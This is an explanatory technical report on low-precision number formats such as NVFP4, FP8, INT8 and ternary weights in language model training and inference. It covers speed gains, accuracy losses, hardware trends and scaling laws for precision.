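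To compare NVFP4 with BF16, NVIDIA took copies of Ultra after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens of training, switched them to BF16 and trained each on another 74 billion tokens. The BF16 copies ended with losses 0.33%, 0.34% and 0.03% lower than the NVFP4 model's. The last figure is hard to interpret because the gap shrank as training became unstable in both formats. Switching to BF16 didn't cure the instability. Because NVIDIA didn't train a complete BF16 copy of Ultra, we also can't tell from these short runs how a model trained in BF16 from the start would have turned out.

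Small gradients still become zero in these runs. NVIDIA trained two copies of a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Nano, on 1 trillion tokens, one in NVFP4 and one in BF16. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the NVFP4 copy had about three times as many zero weight gradients. The number returned to normal when NVIDIA switched a partly trained NVFP4 model to BF16. Many of the lost gradients were below 10^−12, so losing them may not matter much.

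### Speed in 4-bit training

NVFP4's theoretical speed is four times that of BF16 on NVIDIA's GB200 and six times on the GB300. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a paper on a 4-billion-parameter model, reports that training was only about 20% faster in NVFP4 than in BF16. The model's developers used NVFP4 for the first 4.5 trillion tokens and BF16 for the rest of a planned 6 trillion.

In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) measured larger gains on an 8-billion-parameter model in the style of Meta's Llama 3. NVIDIA's standard NVFP4 software raised training speed from 18,800 to 27,600 tokens per second per GPU, and Hu's own software raised it to 37,900.

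The table compares these results with two other sets of measurements. NVIDIA trained two Llama models in FP8 and NVFP4 with otherwise identical settings. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) compares AMD's MXFP4 results with its earlier FP8 results on the same chip, the MI355X. AMD also improved its software between the two sets of results, so the format accounts for only part of those gains.

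| Model | Chip | Change of format | Gain in peak speed | Gain in training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GB200 | FP8 to NVFP4 | 2 times | 1.35 times |
| Llama 3 8B | GB300 | FP8 to NVFP4 | 3 times | 1.31 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GB200 | FP8 to NVFP4 | 2 times | 1.44 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GB300 | FP8 to NVFP4 | 3 times | 1.73 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MI355X | FP8 to MXFP4 | 2 times | 1.13 times |
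| Llama 2 70B (fine-tuning) | MI355X | FP8 to MXFP4 | 2 times | 1.19 times |
| Llama 3 8B, standard software | – | BF16 to NVFP4 | at least 4 times | 1.47 times |
| Llama 3 8B, Hu's software | – | BF16 to NVFP4 | at least 4 times | 2.02 times |
| Dory1.0-4B | – | BF16 to NVFP4 | at least 4 times | 1.2 times |

AMD's figures come from MLPerf Training, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. It measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of accuracy, so the result reflects both the speed of each step and the number of steps a format requires. AMD's 70-billion-parameter model couldn't reach the required accuracy in MXFP4 alone, so AMD finished the run in FP8.

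NVIDIA made the first FP4 submissions to the benchmark in November 2025, and likewise ran the last few iterations in FP8. On Llama 3.1 405B, performance per Blackwell GPU was 42% higher than in the previous round, partly because of general software improvements.

Companies haven't settled on one 4-bit method, and submitters to the June 2026 round used several (MLCommons, 2026). AMD found that stochastic rounding and randomised Hadamard transforms, both part of NVIDIA's method, failed to stabilise its training, while a fixed transform worked. Dory's developers used NVFP4 even in the first and last layers, where NVIDIA recommends wider formats.

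### Why training gains are smaller than peak gains

Faster multiplication speeds up only part of a training step, and Amdahl's law gives the overall gain. If that part takes a share p of the original time and becomes s times as fast, the whole step becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast.

Suppose a training step in FP8 takes 100 milliseconds, with 60 spent on multiplications that can move to FP4 and 40 on everything else. On a GB200, FP4 halves the multiplication time to 30 milliseconds, so the step takes 70 milliseconds and is 1.43 times as fast. On a GB300, FP4 cuts the multiplication time to 20 milliseconds, so the step takes 60 milliseconds and is 1.67 times as fast. The measured gains for Llama 3.1 405B are close to these, at 1.44 and 1.73. They imply that about 61% and 63% of the time went to multiplications that sped up. Even if the multiplications in the example took no time, the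 step would still take 40 milliseconds, which is only 2.5 times as fast.

The same example shows why each successive format saves less time. In BF16, the multiplications would take 120 milliseconds and the whole step 160. Moving to FP8 saves 60 milliseconds, but moving from FP8 to FP4 on a GB200 saves only 30. The other work still takes 40 milliseconds, so its share of the step grows from 25% in BF16 to 57% in FP4.

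Some of that other work is arithmetic in wider formats. In its Llama tests, NVIDIA used NVFP4 only in the feed-forward layers, which do most of the arithmetic, because attention amplifies rounding errors exponentially. Attention can use narrower formats, but the gains so far are modest. FP8 attention sped up NVIDIA's MLPerf training of Llama 3.1 8B by 5%. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) used 4-bit and 8-bit numbers in the attention layers of a similar model and increased training speed by 14%, from 19,173 to 21,795 tokens per second per GPU. But the model's initial outputs differed greatly from those in BF16, and the timing runs were too short to show whether it would learn as well as in BF16.

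GPUs also spend time exchanging data and waiting for each other. In the June 2026 round of MLPerf, NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-V3 about 8% faster by exchanging data while the GPUs were calculating. Spreading the layers more evenly over the GPUs and moving the output layer's multiplication to MXFP8 saved another 4%. On GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model, NVIDIA gained 93% by merging small operations and letting the GPUs run whole training steps without waiting for the host processor. Only the move to MXFP8 involved a shorter format. Communication probably also explains part of the difference between the two Llama models in the table, because the larger one does more arithmetic for each exchange of data.

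Converting numbers to FP4 also takes time. The software has to find the largest value in each block, calculate the scale, round the numbers and arrange them in the order the tensor cores need. NVFP4's tensor-wide scale requires an extra pass through memory, because the software can't round any numbers until it has found the largest one in the tensor. Hu's software is faster than NVIDIA's mainly because it combines these steps with the operations that produce the numbers. The conversion time may explain why the GB300 gained no more than the GB200 on Llama 3 8B despite its faster FP4 arithmetic.

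New chips also fall short of their peaks. NVIDIA (2026) reports that in the November 2026 round, systems with Rubin GPUs achieved up to twice the performance of those with Blackwell Ultra. Rubin's FP8 peak is 3.5 times that of Blackwell Ultra.

### How quickly new formats spread

In May 2025, Epoch AI studied which formats developers had used to train 837 notable models released since 2008. It used a language model to search technical reports and published code, and identified the format for 272 of the models. FP16 and BF16 each accounted for half of new models about three years after their introduction and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it could be standard by about 2028, and 4-bit training may follow.

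The automatic labels seem fairly reliable. Epoch checked 194 of them by hand and found eight mistakes. A larger set of 570 models, including less notable ones, showed very similar trends. Missing data are a bigger problem. The study has no format for two-thirds of the models, and developers of many recent high-profile models publish few details. Epoch found that early adopters tended to be developers of the largest models, so the missing models could make adoption look slower than it was. The projection rests on only two earlier formats.

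Evidence from 2026 is broadly consistent with FP8 becoming standard by 2028. Ganti predicted full adoption by mid-2025, which was too early, since Epoch still described FP8 training as emerging in May 2025. By June 2026, some hardware companies were using FP8 routinely. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), Cisco calls its FP8 method on NVIDIA chips "established", and Dell also used FP8. BF16 remains common too, and both Hu and Dory's developers measured their 4-bit gains against it.

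NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra in the 4-bit format NVFP4 about two years before FP8 was projected to become standard, so some developers may move from BF16 to 4 bits without using FP8 for most of their training. The evidence for such a shift is still narrow, because neither the Nemotron models nor MLPerf entries show what most developers use. NVIDIA developed both Nemotron and NVFP4 and sells the chips that run the format, and companies enter MLPerf to show how fast their hardware can be.

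## Running trained models in INT8 and narrower formats

Inference, the running of a finished model, tolerates rounding better than training does, so developers can train a model in 16 bits and quantise it afterwards. A few unusually large numbers mostly determine how much accuracy is lost. The speedup often depends more on the chip's memory than on its arithmetic.

### Quantising a short list of weights

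To quantise a list of numbers to INT8, software divides each by a scale s, rounds to the nearest whole number and clips anything outside the range −127 to 127. The usual scale is the largest magnitude in the list divided by 127, so the largest number just fits. Multiplying by s converts the integers back.

Take the earlier layer with weights 0.5, −1, 2 and 1.5, inputs 2, 3, 1 and 4, and an exact output of 6.

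1. The weights' scale is 2/127, or about 0.0157, and the inputs' scale is 4/127, or about 0.0315.
2. After division and rounding, the weights are 32, −64, 127 and 95, and the inputs are 64, 95, 32 and 127.
3. The chip multiplies the pairs and adds the products in a 32-bit integer: 2,048 − 6,080 + 4,064 + 12,065 = 12,097.
4. Multiplying by both scales gives 12,097 × (2/127) × (4/127) = 6.0001.

The tiny error is partly luck. The first two weights are each off by 0.8%, but the errors in the products nearly cancel.

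Adding a fifth weight of 100 whose input is 0 leaves the right answer at 6 but raises the weights' scale to 100/127, or 0.79. The first four weights become 1, −1, 3 and 2, which convert back to 0.79, −0.79, 2.36 and 1.57. The output is now 7.9, which is 32% too high, even though the outlier contributed nothing to the sum.

### Remedies for outliers

The simplest remedy is to use more scales. In a weight matrix, each output can have its own scale, so an outlier among one output's weights doesn't affect the other outputs. This adds almost no computation, because the chip can finish the integer sum before it applies the scale.

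In large language models, the largest outliers are usually in the activations, and they tend to stay in the same few input channels. A separate scale for each input channel would isolate these outliers, but the products in each sum would then have different scales, so the chip could no longer add them as plain integers.

Two methods from 2022 avoid this problem. *LLM.int8()*, by Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, picks out the input channels that contain values of 6 or more and multiplies those in FP16 and the rest in INT8. More than 99.9% of the values stay in 8 bits, and the method caused no measurable loss of accuracy in models of up to 175 billion parameters. However, the splitting takes time and could make smaller models slower than in FP16.

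*SmoothQuant*, by Xiao, Lin and colleagues, scales down extreme activations before the model runs and scales up the matching weights to compensate. Suppose a channel's activations reach 100 while its weights reach only 1. Dividing the activations by 10 and multiplying the weights by 10 leaves every product unchanged, and both now reach 10. Without the extreme values, all the multiplications can run in INT8. The method made inference up to 1.56 times as fast as in FP16 and halved memory use, with little loss of accuracy.

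Block scaling is a compromise between one scale for a whole row and one for every channel. If the outlier of 100 falls in a different block, the scale for the first four weights returns to 2/127 and the output to 6.0001. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of block size on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model using the crest factor, which is the largest value in a group divided by the group's root-mean-square value. With one scale per channel, a quarter of the model's tensors had an average crest factor above 12. With blocks of 32 values, a quarter were above 3.0, and with blocks of 16, a quarter were above 2.4.

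Developers can also use quantisation-aware training, which adapts the model to rounding. The forward pass uses rounded weights, so the loss includes the error that rounding causes. Rounding is a step function whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so training with its exact gradient would leave the weights unchanged. The backward pass therefore ignores the rounding, and the software applies the updates to a more precise copy of the weights. Over many steps, the weights settle at values that still work well after rounding.

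### Accuracy in recent models

Running models in 8 bits now causes only small losses in accuracy. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, a 2025 conference paper by Kurtic, Marques and colleagues, tested the Llama 3.1 models and found no meaningful loss from using FP8 for both weights and activations. Well-tuned INT8 lost 1% to 3%. Storing only the weights in INT4 and multiplying in 16 bits was about as accurate as INT8.

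Accuracy is harder to preserve in four-bit formats, but large models lose fairly little. In 2025, NVIDIA converted DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model, from FP8 to the four-bit format NVFP4. Its score fell from 85% to 84% on MMLU-Pro, from 81% to 80% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 77% to 76% on a coding test. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 89% to 91%, which suggests that differences of a point or two are within random variation.

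Benchmark scores can hide changes in behaviour, because a quantised model may get different questions wrong from the original and still have the same total. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each quantised model's next-token probabilities with those of the BF16 original. This measure is good for ranking formats but doesn't show how many answers a user would lose.

Some developers now release models with most of their weights already in 4 bits. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, store their expert layers, which hold most of the parameters, in MXFP4. The larger one has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas at 16 bits it would need about 234 gigabytes. The Chinese company Moonshot used quantisation-aware training to put the expert layers of Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, into INT4. Moonshot reported that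 this roughly doubled the speed at which the model generates text. It ran all its published benchmarks in INT4, so the scores apply to the model that people download, but they don't show what a 16-bit version would have scored.

Both NVIDIA and AMD make chips that can run inference in four-bit formats. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* lists results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, running in FP4 on NVIDIA's B200 and AMD's MI355X.

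### INT8 against FP8

INT8 and FP8 both use 8 bits per value, but FP8's values are closer together near zero, so small numbers are less likely to be rounded to zero when they share a scale with a large one. The table shows the same example in both formats, using E4M3 for FP8 and quantising the inputs too.

| Format | Output without the outlier | Largest error in the four weights | Output with the outlier | Largest error in the four weights |
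|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 6 | – | 6 | – |
| INT8 | 6.0001 | 0.8% | 7.9 | 57% |
| FP8 | 5.86 | 4.8% | 5.95 | 3.3% |

Without the outlier, INT8 is more accurate than FP8 because it uses all its bits for precision. The outlier hardly affects FP8 but makes INT8 useless for the smaller weights.

The main argument for FP8 is that it works with coarse scales and needs little tuning. A model trained in FP8 can also run in FP8 without conversion. The argument for INT8 is that integer circuits use less chip area and energy, and that block scaling already handles most outliers, which makes FP8's extra range unnecessary.

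Chen and colleagues, mostly at ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, tested the second argument. They calculated that INT8 with MX-style blocks is more accurate than FP8 whenever the crest factor is below 7.55. A block of 32 values always meets this condition, because its crest factor is at most √32, or about 5.7. For 4-bit formats with blocks of 16, the threshold is 2.39, so which format is more accurate depends on the data.

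The next table shows typical errors relative to the size of the original values, calculated from the measured signal-to-noise ratios. The rotation is a random Hadamard transform, which spreads outliers across neighbouring values. NVINT4 is an integer version of NVFP4 with the same blocks and scales.

| Format | Typical error | Typical error after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| FP8, blocks of 32 | 2.7% | – |
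| INT8, blocks of 32 | 1.0% | – |
| NVFP4 | 9.3% | 9.6% |
| NVINT4 | 9.4% | 8.3% |

This measure somewhat favours integers. It compares the total error with the total size of the values, so a block with one huge number scores well even if its small numbers have all become zero. The comparison of next-token probabilities doesn't have this weakness, and INT8 did better there too, with results closer to the BF16 original than FP8's on all 12 models tested, which ranged from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. At 4 bits, floating point did better on all 12 models, but after rotation NVINT4 did better than NVFP4 on all of them.

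At 8 bits, the choice between integer and floating-point formats has little effect on accuracy. When Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model in three formats, it averaged 64.45% on six common-sense tests in BF16, 64.30% in INT8 and 64.05% in FP8. The choice has a larger effect on hardware. In their model of the circuits, INT8 needed 37% less energy and 21% less area than FP8 at the same speed. A unit that handled both 8-bit and 4-bit integers needed 25% less energy and 34% less area than its floating-point equivalent. These are estimates for the matrix unit alone, and the saving for a whole chip would be smaller.

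With coarse scaling, where each channel has one scale, the same data support FP8 less strongly than Chen and colleagues suggest. They conclude that floating point is better in most cases because a quarter of tensors have crest factors of 12 or more. But the median is 6.2, which is below the threshold where FP8 becomes better than INT8. FP8's advantage comes from a minority of tensors with extreme outliers, though large errors in a few layers can be enough to ruin a model's accuracy.

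### INT8's decline on NVIDIA's chips

NVIDIA has nevertheless moved away from INT8. The 96% cut on Blackwell Ultra left its INT8 peak at less than a tenth of the H100's and about a quarter of the A100's. NVIDIA lists the lower speed in its specifications without explaining it. The most likely reason is that removing most of the integer hardware helped make room on the chip for faster FP4 arithmetic. By 2025, FP8 could do nearly everything customers had used INT8 for.

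The shift away from INT8 looks permanent. In NVIDIA's preliminary figures, Rubin, the successor to Blackwell Ultra, has an INT8 peak of 250 trillion operations per second, about a seventieth of its FP8 peak.

Other chipmakers have kept INT8. In Epoch AI's data, AMD's MI325X reaches 2,600 trillion INT8 operations per second, and Google's TPU v6e reaches 1,800 trillion, twice its 16-bit speed. AMD's newer MI355X is as fast in INT8 as in FP8. Google added FP8 with its next TPU, Ironwood, and quotes that chip's peak in FP8. Epoch AI lists no INT8 speed for Intel's Gaudi3 or Amazon's Trainium2, though a blank can also mean missing data.

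Software written for INT8 arithmetic therefore runs well on an A100, an H100 or an AMD chip but poorly on NVIDIA's newest chips. Block-scaled INT8, the version that did best in Chen and colleagues' tests, is at a further disadvantage because Blackwell's tensor cores apply block scales in hardware only for floating-point formats.

### Why memory often sets the speed

A language model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the weights it uses from memory. The roofline model estimates how long this takes. It assumes that a chip can read and calculate at the same time, so a step takes as long as the slower of the two:

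time = max(operations / peak throughput, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds. Generating a token takes one multiply and one add per weight, or 16 billion operations. At 990 teraFLOP/s, the tensor cores finish these in 0.016 milliseconds, so they are idle more than 99% of the time.

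The H100's tensor cores have no 4-bit mode, so the software expands 4-bit weights to 16 bits on the chip before multiplying. The arithmetic is no faster than with 16-bit weights, but the chip reads only a quarter as many bytes of weights from memory.

| Weights | Data to read | Reading time | Arithmetic, one request | Most tokens per second, one request | Arithmetic, 512 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
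| 16-bit | 16 GB | 4.8 ms | 0.016 ms | 209 | 8.3 ms |
| 8-bit | 8 GB | 2.4 ms | 0.008 ms | 419 | 4.1 ms |
| 4-bit | 4 GB | 1.2 ms | 0.016 ms | 838 | 8.3 ms |

For a single request, halving the bits per weight can at most double the speed, even if peak throughput rises by more. Block scales reduce the gain slightly because they take up extra bits. On Blackwell Ultra, going from FP8 to NVFP4 triples peak throughput but cuts the bits per weight only from 8 to 4.5, including the scales, so a single request can run at most 1.8 times as fast.

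When a chip serves many requests together, it can read each weight once and use it for all of them, so arithmetic takes up a larger share of the work. The H100's arithmetic takes as long as its reading at about 296 requests, whether the weights and the arithmetic are both 16-bit or both 8-bit. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic, the number drops to about 74. At 512 requests, arithmetic takes longer than reading, so 8-bit arithmetic still halves the time, but 4-bit weights with 16-bit arithmetic are no faster than 16-bit weights.

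A long prompt has the same effect as a large batch, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens at once. Processing a 10,000-token prompt with this model takes at least 160 milliseconds in FP16 and 80 in FP8, while loading the weights takes only a few milliseconds. Faster arithmetic therefore mostly shortens the wait for the first token, while reducing memory traffic speeds up later tokens.

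The roofline also limits the harm from NVIDIA's cut to INT8 speed. A chip can store weights in INT8 and convert them before multiplying, which still halves the memory traffic for weights compared with 16 bits. Blackwell Ultra's slow INT8 arithmetic matters only if the chip multiplies in INT8. Arithmetic would then become the bottleneck at about 10 simultaneous requests, given the chip's memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second.

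Larger batches slow the output each user receives. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes MLCommons results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a system with 72 Rubin GPUs. With five simultaneous requests, the system generated 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it generated 61 times as many in total (48,929 per second), but only a fifth as many for each user (32 per second), and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token.

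Context also uses memory. To avoid reprocessing a conversation for every new token, the chip stores intermediate results for each earlier token in a key-value cache. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this cache takes 131 kilobytes per token at 16 bits. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore needs 13 gigabytes, nearly as much as the weights, and the chip has to read it all for each new token. Quantising only the weights to 4 bits would then cut the total from 29 gigabytes to 17, a reduction by a factor of 1.7 instead of 4. Each conversation has its own cache, so a batch can't share one read of it as it can with the weights. Software can also quantise the cache, which leaves room for more conversations.

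### Capacity to run AI agents

AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, use this memory heavily. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agents now account for most of the traffic on commercial inference systems. Its benchmark of coding agents has contexts of up to a million tokens, and a system with enough memory can reuse more than 95% of the context from its cache.

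Peak throughput is a poor guide to how well a chip handles agent work. Epoch AI found that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so the average unit of 8-bit computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* bases this finding on chip sales and on the index that Li introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026).

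The gap is much wider between individual chips. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index rates NVIDIA's GB300 at about 25 times the H100's capacity for agent work, though its 8-bit peak is only 2.5 times as high. No single specification explains the 25-fold difference. The GB300's 4-bit peak is 7.5 times the H100's 8-bit peak, and its memory is about 2.4 times as fast and 3.6 times as large, but these advantages can compound. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro needs at least 800 gigabytes at 4 bits. Eight H100s have only 640 gigabytes in total, so the model has to be spread over more GPUs, which exchange data over slower links.

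A GPU's capacity depends on its links to other GPUs. In Epoch AI's index, a Blackwell Ultra GPU has about 1.9 times as much capacity in a GB300 NVL72 system, where 72 GPUs share a fast connection, as in a group of eight, although its 8-bit peak is the same in both.

The index models particular workloads, and arithmetic-heavy work such as processing many new prompts would presumably show a smaller gain. Measurements of agent work also show a large gain, though. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* covers NVIDIA's published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each GPU in a GB300 NVL72 could serve 57.5 agents at once, compared with 1.4 for the older H200, which has the same peak speeds as the H100 but more memory. Per megawatt, the lead was 20-fold.

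Storage outside the GPU can also greatly increase output. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by WEKA, which sells data storage, and the cloud company Nebius. They ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight B300 GPUs for eight hours with 512 active coding sessions. When the system could keep context only in GPU memory, 60% of its prompt processing was repeated work. Adding shared flash storage for the context raised output per GPU 3.7-fold, a larger gain than the step from FP8 to NVFP4 adds to the chip's peak speed.

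A higher peak speed doesn't always make inference cheaper. At July 2026 prices, SemiAnalysis found that running DeepSeek V4 Pro for agent work cost 10% more on the B300 than on the B200, although the B300's dense FP4 peak is 50% higher. The two chips ran different serving software, which may account for some of the difference.

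## How much gain is left in fewer bits

Going from 4-bit to 1-bit numbers takes only two more halvings. If each doubled peak speed, as most earlier halvings did, peak speed would become four times as high. At one doubling every 2.3 years, FP32 speed takes 4.6 years to grow that much.

The real gain would probably be smaller, partly because scale factors don't shrink with the numbers. NVFP4's scales add half a bit to each number, so going from 4 bits to 1 would cut storage from 4.5 bits per number to 1.5, a factor of three. Arithmetic would benefit less than storage, and models might lose too much accuracy.

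### Hardware returns below 4 bits

A multiplier's size falls with the square of the number of bits, so a 4-bit multiplier has little left to save. The budget below shows where the energy would go instead. It uses the 45-nanometre energies listed earlier, with these assumptions:

- Multiplication takes 0.2 picojoules at 8 bits and changes with the square of the number of bits.
- Adding to a 32-bit integer sum takes 0.1 picojoules at every length.
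- Each matrix instruction has an overhead of 30 picojoules, or about 0.06 per multiply-add.
- The chip reads inputs from a small on-chip memory and uses each one 16 times. Numbers of 4 bits or fewer also carry half a bit of scale.

| Bits | Multiplication | Sum | Instruction | Reading inputs | Total (picojoules) | Gain from this halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 3.99 | – |
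| 16 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 1.27 | 3.1 times |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 2.5 times |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 1.2 times |

The first three halvings, from 32 bits to 4, cut the energy per multiply-add by a factor of 13. The last two, from 4 bits to 1, would cut it by only about a third, which would allow roughly 1.5 times as many operations at the same power. At 1 bit, accumulating the sum would take more than half the energy and the multiplication less than 2%.

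The estimate depends most on how much energy the sum is assumed to take. Very short numbers have small products, so a chip can add several products in a narrow adder before it needs a wide one. If the sum took half as much energy at every length, going from 4 bits to 1 would allow 1.7 times as many operations. A fourfold gain would require sums and instructions to take almost no energy.

Text generation could gain more, because reading the weights often limits its speed. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier H100 example, the weights would shrink from 4.5 gigabytes to 1.5, including scales. The speed limit for a single short request would rise from about 740 tokens per second to 2,230. But with 100,000 tokens of context, the chip would also have to read a 13-gigabyte cache, so generation would be only 1.2 times as fast.

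### The case for 7 or 8 bits

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and amount of training data. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Kumar, Ankner and colleagues added the number of bits to this formula. They trained 465 language models at 3 to 16 bits, most with 30 million to 220 million parameters, and checked their predictions on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, trained on up to 26 billion tokens.

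They found that using fewer bits has much the same effect as having fewer parameters. If the weights, activations and attention calculations all use P bits, a model with N parameters performs like a full-precision model with

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

parameters, where γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The predicted loss is A/N_eff^α + B/D^β + E, where D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are fitted constants.

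Shorter numbers lower the effective parameter count, but they also reduce the compute each parameter needs. Kumar and colleagues assumed that training compute is proportional to N × D × P (parameters × data × bits), so halving the bits allows twice as many parameters with the same compute and data. The table shows this trade-off with compute and data fixed. It uses γ = 4, chosen for this report because it puts the best precision at 7.6 bits, within their estimate of 7 to 8.

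| Bits | Parameters the budget buys | Effective share | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| 8 | 200 | 65% | 129 |
| 4 | 400 | 25% | 101 |
| 2 | 800 | 6% | 49 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 1% | 17 |

By this reasoning, 16-bit training uses more bits than it needs, but training below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large to reach the same loss.

When a model was quantised after training, the damage grew with the number of training tokens per parameter, and exponentially as the number of bits fell. Beyond a certain point, more training made the quantised model worse, possibly because longer training packs more information into the weights, so rounding destroys more of it. This matters because developers often train small models for much longer than makes the best use of a training budget, to make them cheaper to run. The best use is about 20 tokens per parameter,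 but Llama 3 8B was trained on about 2,000. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) cites a second study, by Ouyang and colleagues, that also found fully trained models more fragile when quantised.

Kumar and colleagues cautioned that they had used only one architecture and measured loss rather than performance on tasks. They also fitted the law to integer formats and rounded numbers only in the forward pass.

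Tim Dettmers, who co-developed LLM.int8(), drew a much stronger conclusion. According to The Decoder's *Scaling laws for precision*, he called the study the most important paper in a long time and said it showed that quantisation had reached its limits. He thought even 8-bit training was nearing its limit for models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. Dettmers (2026), in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, says he had already left the field in August 2024, partly because efficiency research had diminishing returns.

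In a December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers extended the argument to chips as a whole. He described 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, tensor cores and faster memory as one-off features that chipmakers had used up. He argued that any further change to number formats would either save memory but make computing less efficient, or do the reverse.

### Later evidence on 4-bit training

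Kumar and colleagues' formula fits short floating-point formats poorly. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025) tested it in 366 training runs, mostly on models with 41 million to 679 million parameters, and proposed a replacement. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) also notes the poor fit, but confirms that the effects of rounding different parts of a model multiply together.

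The replacement formula adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty grows with the amount of data relative to the model's size and shrinks as the format gains exponent or mantissa bits. It is also proportional to the logarithm of the block size, so reducing blocks from 128 numbers to 16 lowers it by 43%. With blocks of 128, the best precision rises with the training budget but stays between 4 and 8 bits for budgets from 10^21 to 10^31 operations.

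The same formula implies that too much data eventually harms a model trained in a short format. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the predicted threshold for harm is 1,730 trillion tokens in BF16, 27 trillion in FP8 and 0.4 trillion in FP4 (400 tokens per parameter). NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model in NVFP4 on more than 800 tokens per parameter. Its gap to FP8 widened, but only to slightly more than 1.5%, which seems too small for the extra data to have done harm. NVIDIA used smaller blocks and several techniques to limit rounding errors, so the threshold probably depends heavily on the training method.

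In *Quartet*, Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025) found a stronger case for 4 bits. They ran all three matrix multiplications of each linear layer in MXFP4 and measured two penalties relative to FP8. With their method, rounding in the forward pass had the same effect as cutting the model to 64% of its parameters, and rounding in the backward pass had the same effect as cutting the training data to 94%.

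If FP4 doubles the speed, a budget that can train 100 parameters in FP8 can train 200 in FP4, of which 128 are effective. The table above gives a ratio of only 78 to 100. The difference comes partly from the training method. Among the other 4-bit methods that Castro and colleagues tested, the best kept 50% of the parameters effective, two kept only 1%, and two were unstable.

Castro and colleagues fitted their law to models with 30 million to 200 million parameters and used a 7-billion-parameter model only to check stability. In training on an RTX 5090, their software ran the layers up to 1.8 times as fast as FP8. At 64% efficiency, FP4 has to be at least 1.56 times as fast as FP8 to be worthwhile, before counting the small loss of data efficiency. Of the six measured FP8-to-FP4 gains in the earlier training table, only the 1.73-fold gain for Llama 3.1 405B on the GB300 exceeded that. The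 required speedup is probably lower for NVIDIA's method, which keeps the most sensitive layers in wider formats. Faster inference can also justify 4-bit training when the training itself saves little.

These results contradict the forecast that 4-bit training would need far larger models. NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter NVFP4 model had a loss about 1.5% higher than its BF16 counterpart, presumably a much smaller increase than removing three-quarters of its parameters would cause. Dettmers's doubts about Llama 3.1 405B also now look mistaken, since NVIDIA has trained that model mostly in NVFP4. The warning about quantising heavily trained models still holds, but developers can avoid much of the damage by training with rounding from the start. Kumar and colleagues found that models trained in low precision lost less when quantised further. Their warning about formats below 4 bits is harder to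 judge, because the large NVFP4 runs don't test it.

### Ternary and 1-bit models

The best-known attempts to go below 4 bits use ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each weight needs log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits in theory, or 1.6 bits when five weights are packed into one byte. The chip doesn't need a multiplier for ternary weights, because it can add the input, subtract it or skip it.

These ternary models are much smaller than the largest 4-bit ones. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026) lists a released model from Microsoft with 2 billion parameters and two from OpenBMB with 0.5 billion and 3 billion. It also reports that exporting a ternary model through BF16 can undo most of the weight changes from training at a low learning rate. *TernaryLM* (2026) covers a 132-million-parameter model and leaves larger ones to future work.

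The November 2026 paper *Ternix* (2026) compares a ternary model with a 4-bit one. The scores are percentages.

| | Ternix-9B | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | ternary | 4-bit |
| File size | 2.53 GB | 1.56 GB |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 69.7 | 58.9 |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Coding (MBPP+) | 50.8 | 55.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.4 | 58.1 |
| Average of seven tests | 50.2 | 48.7 |

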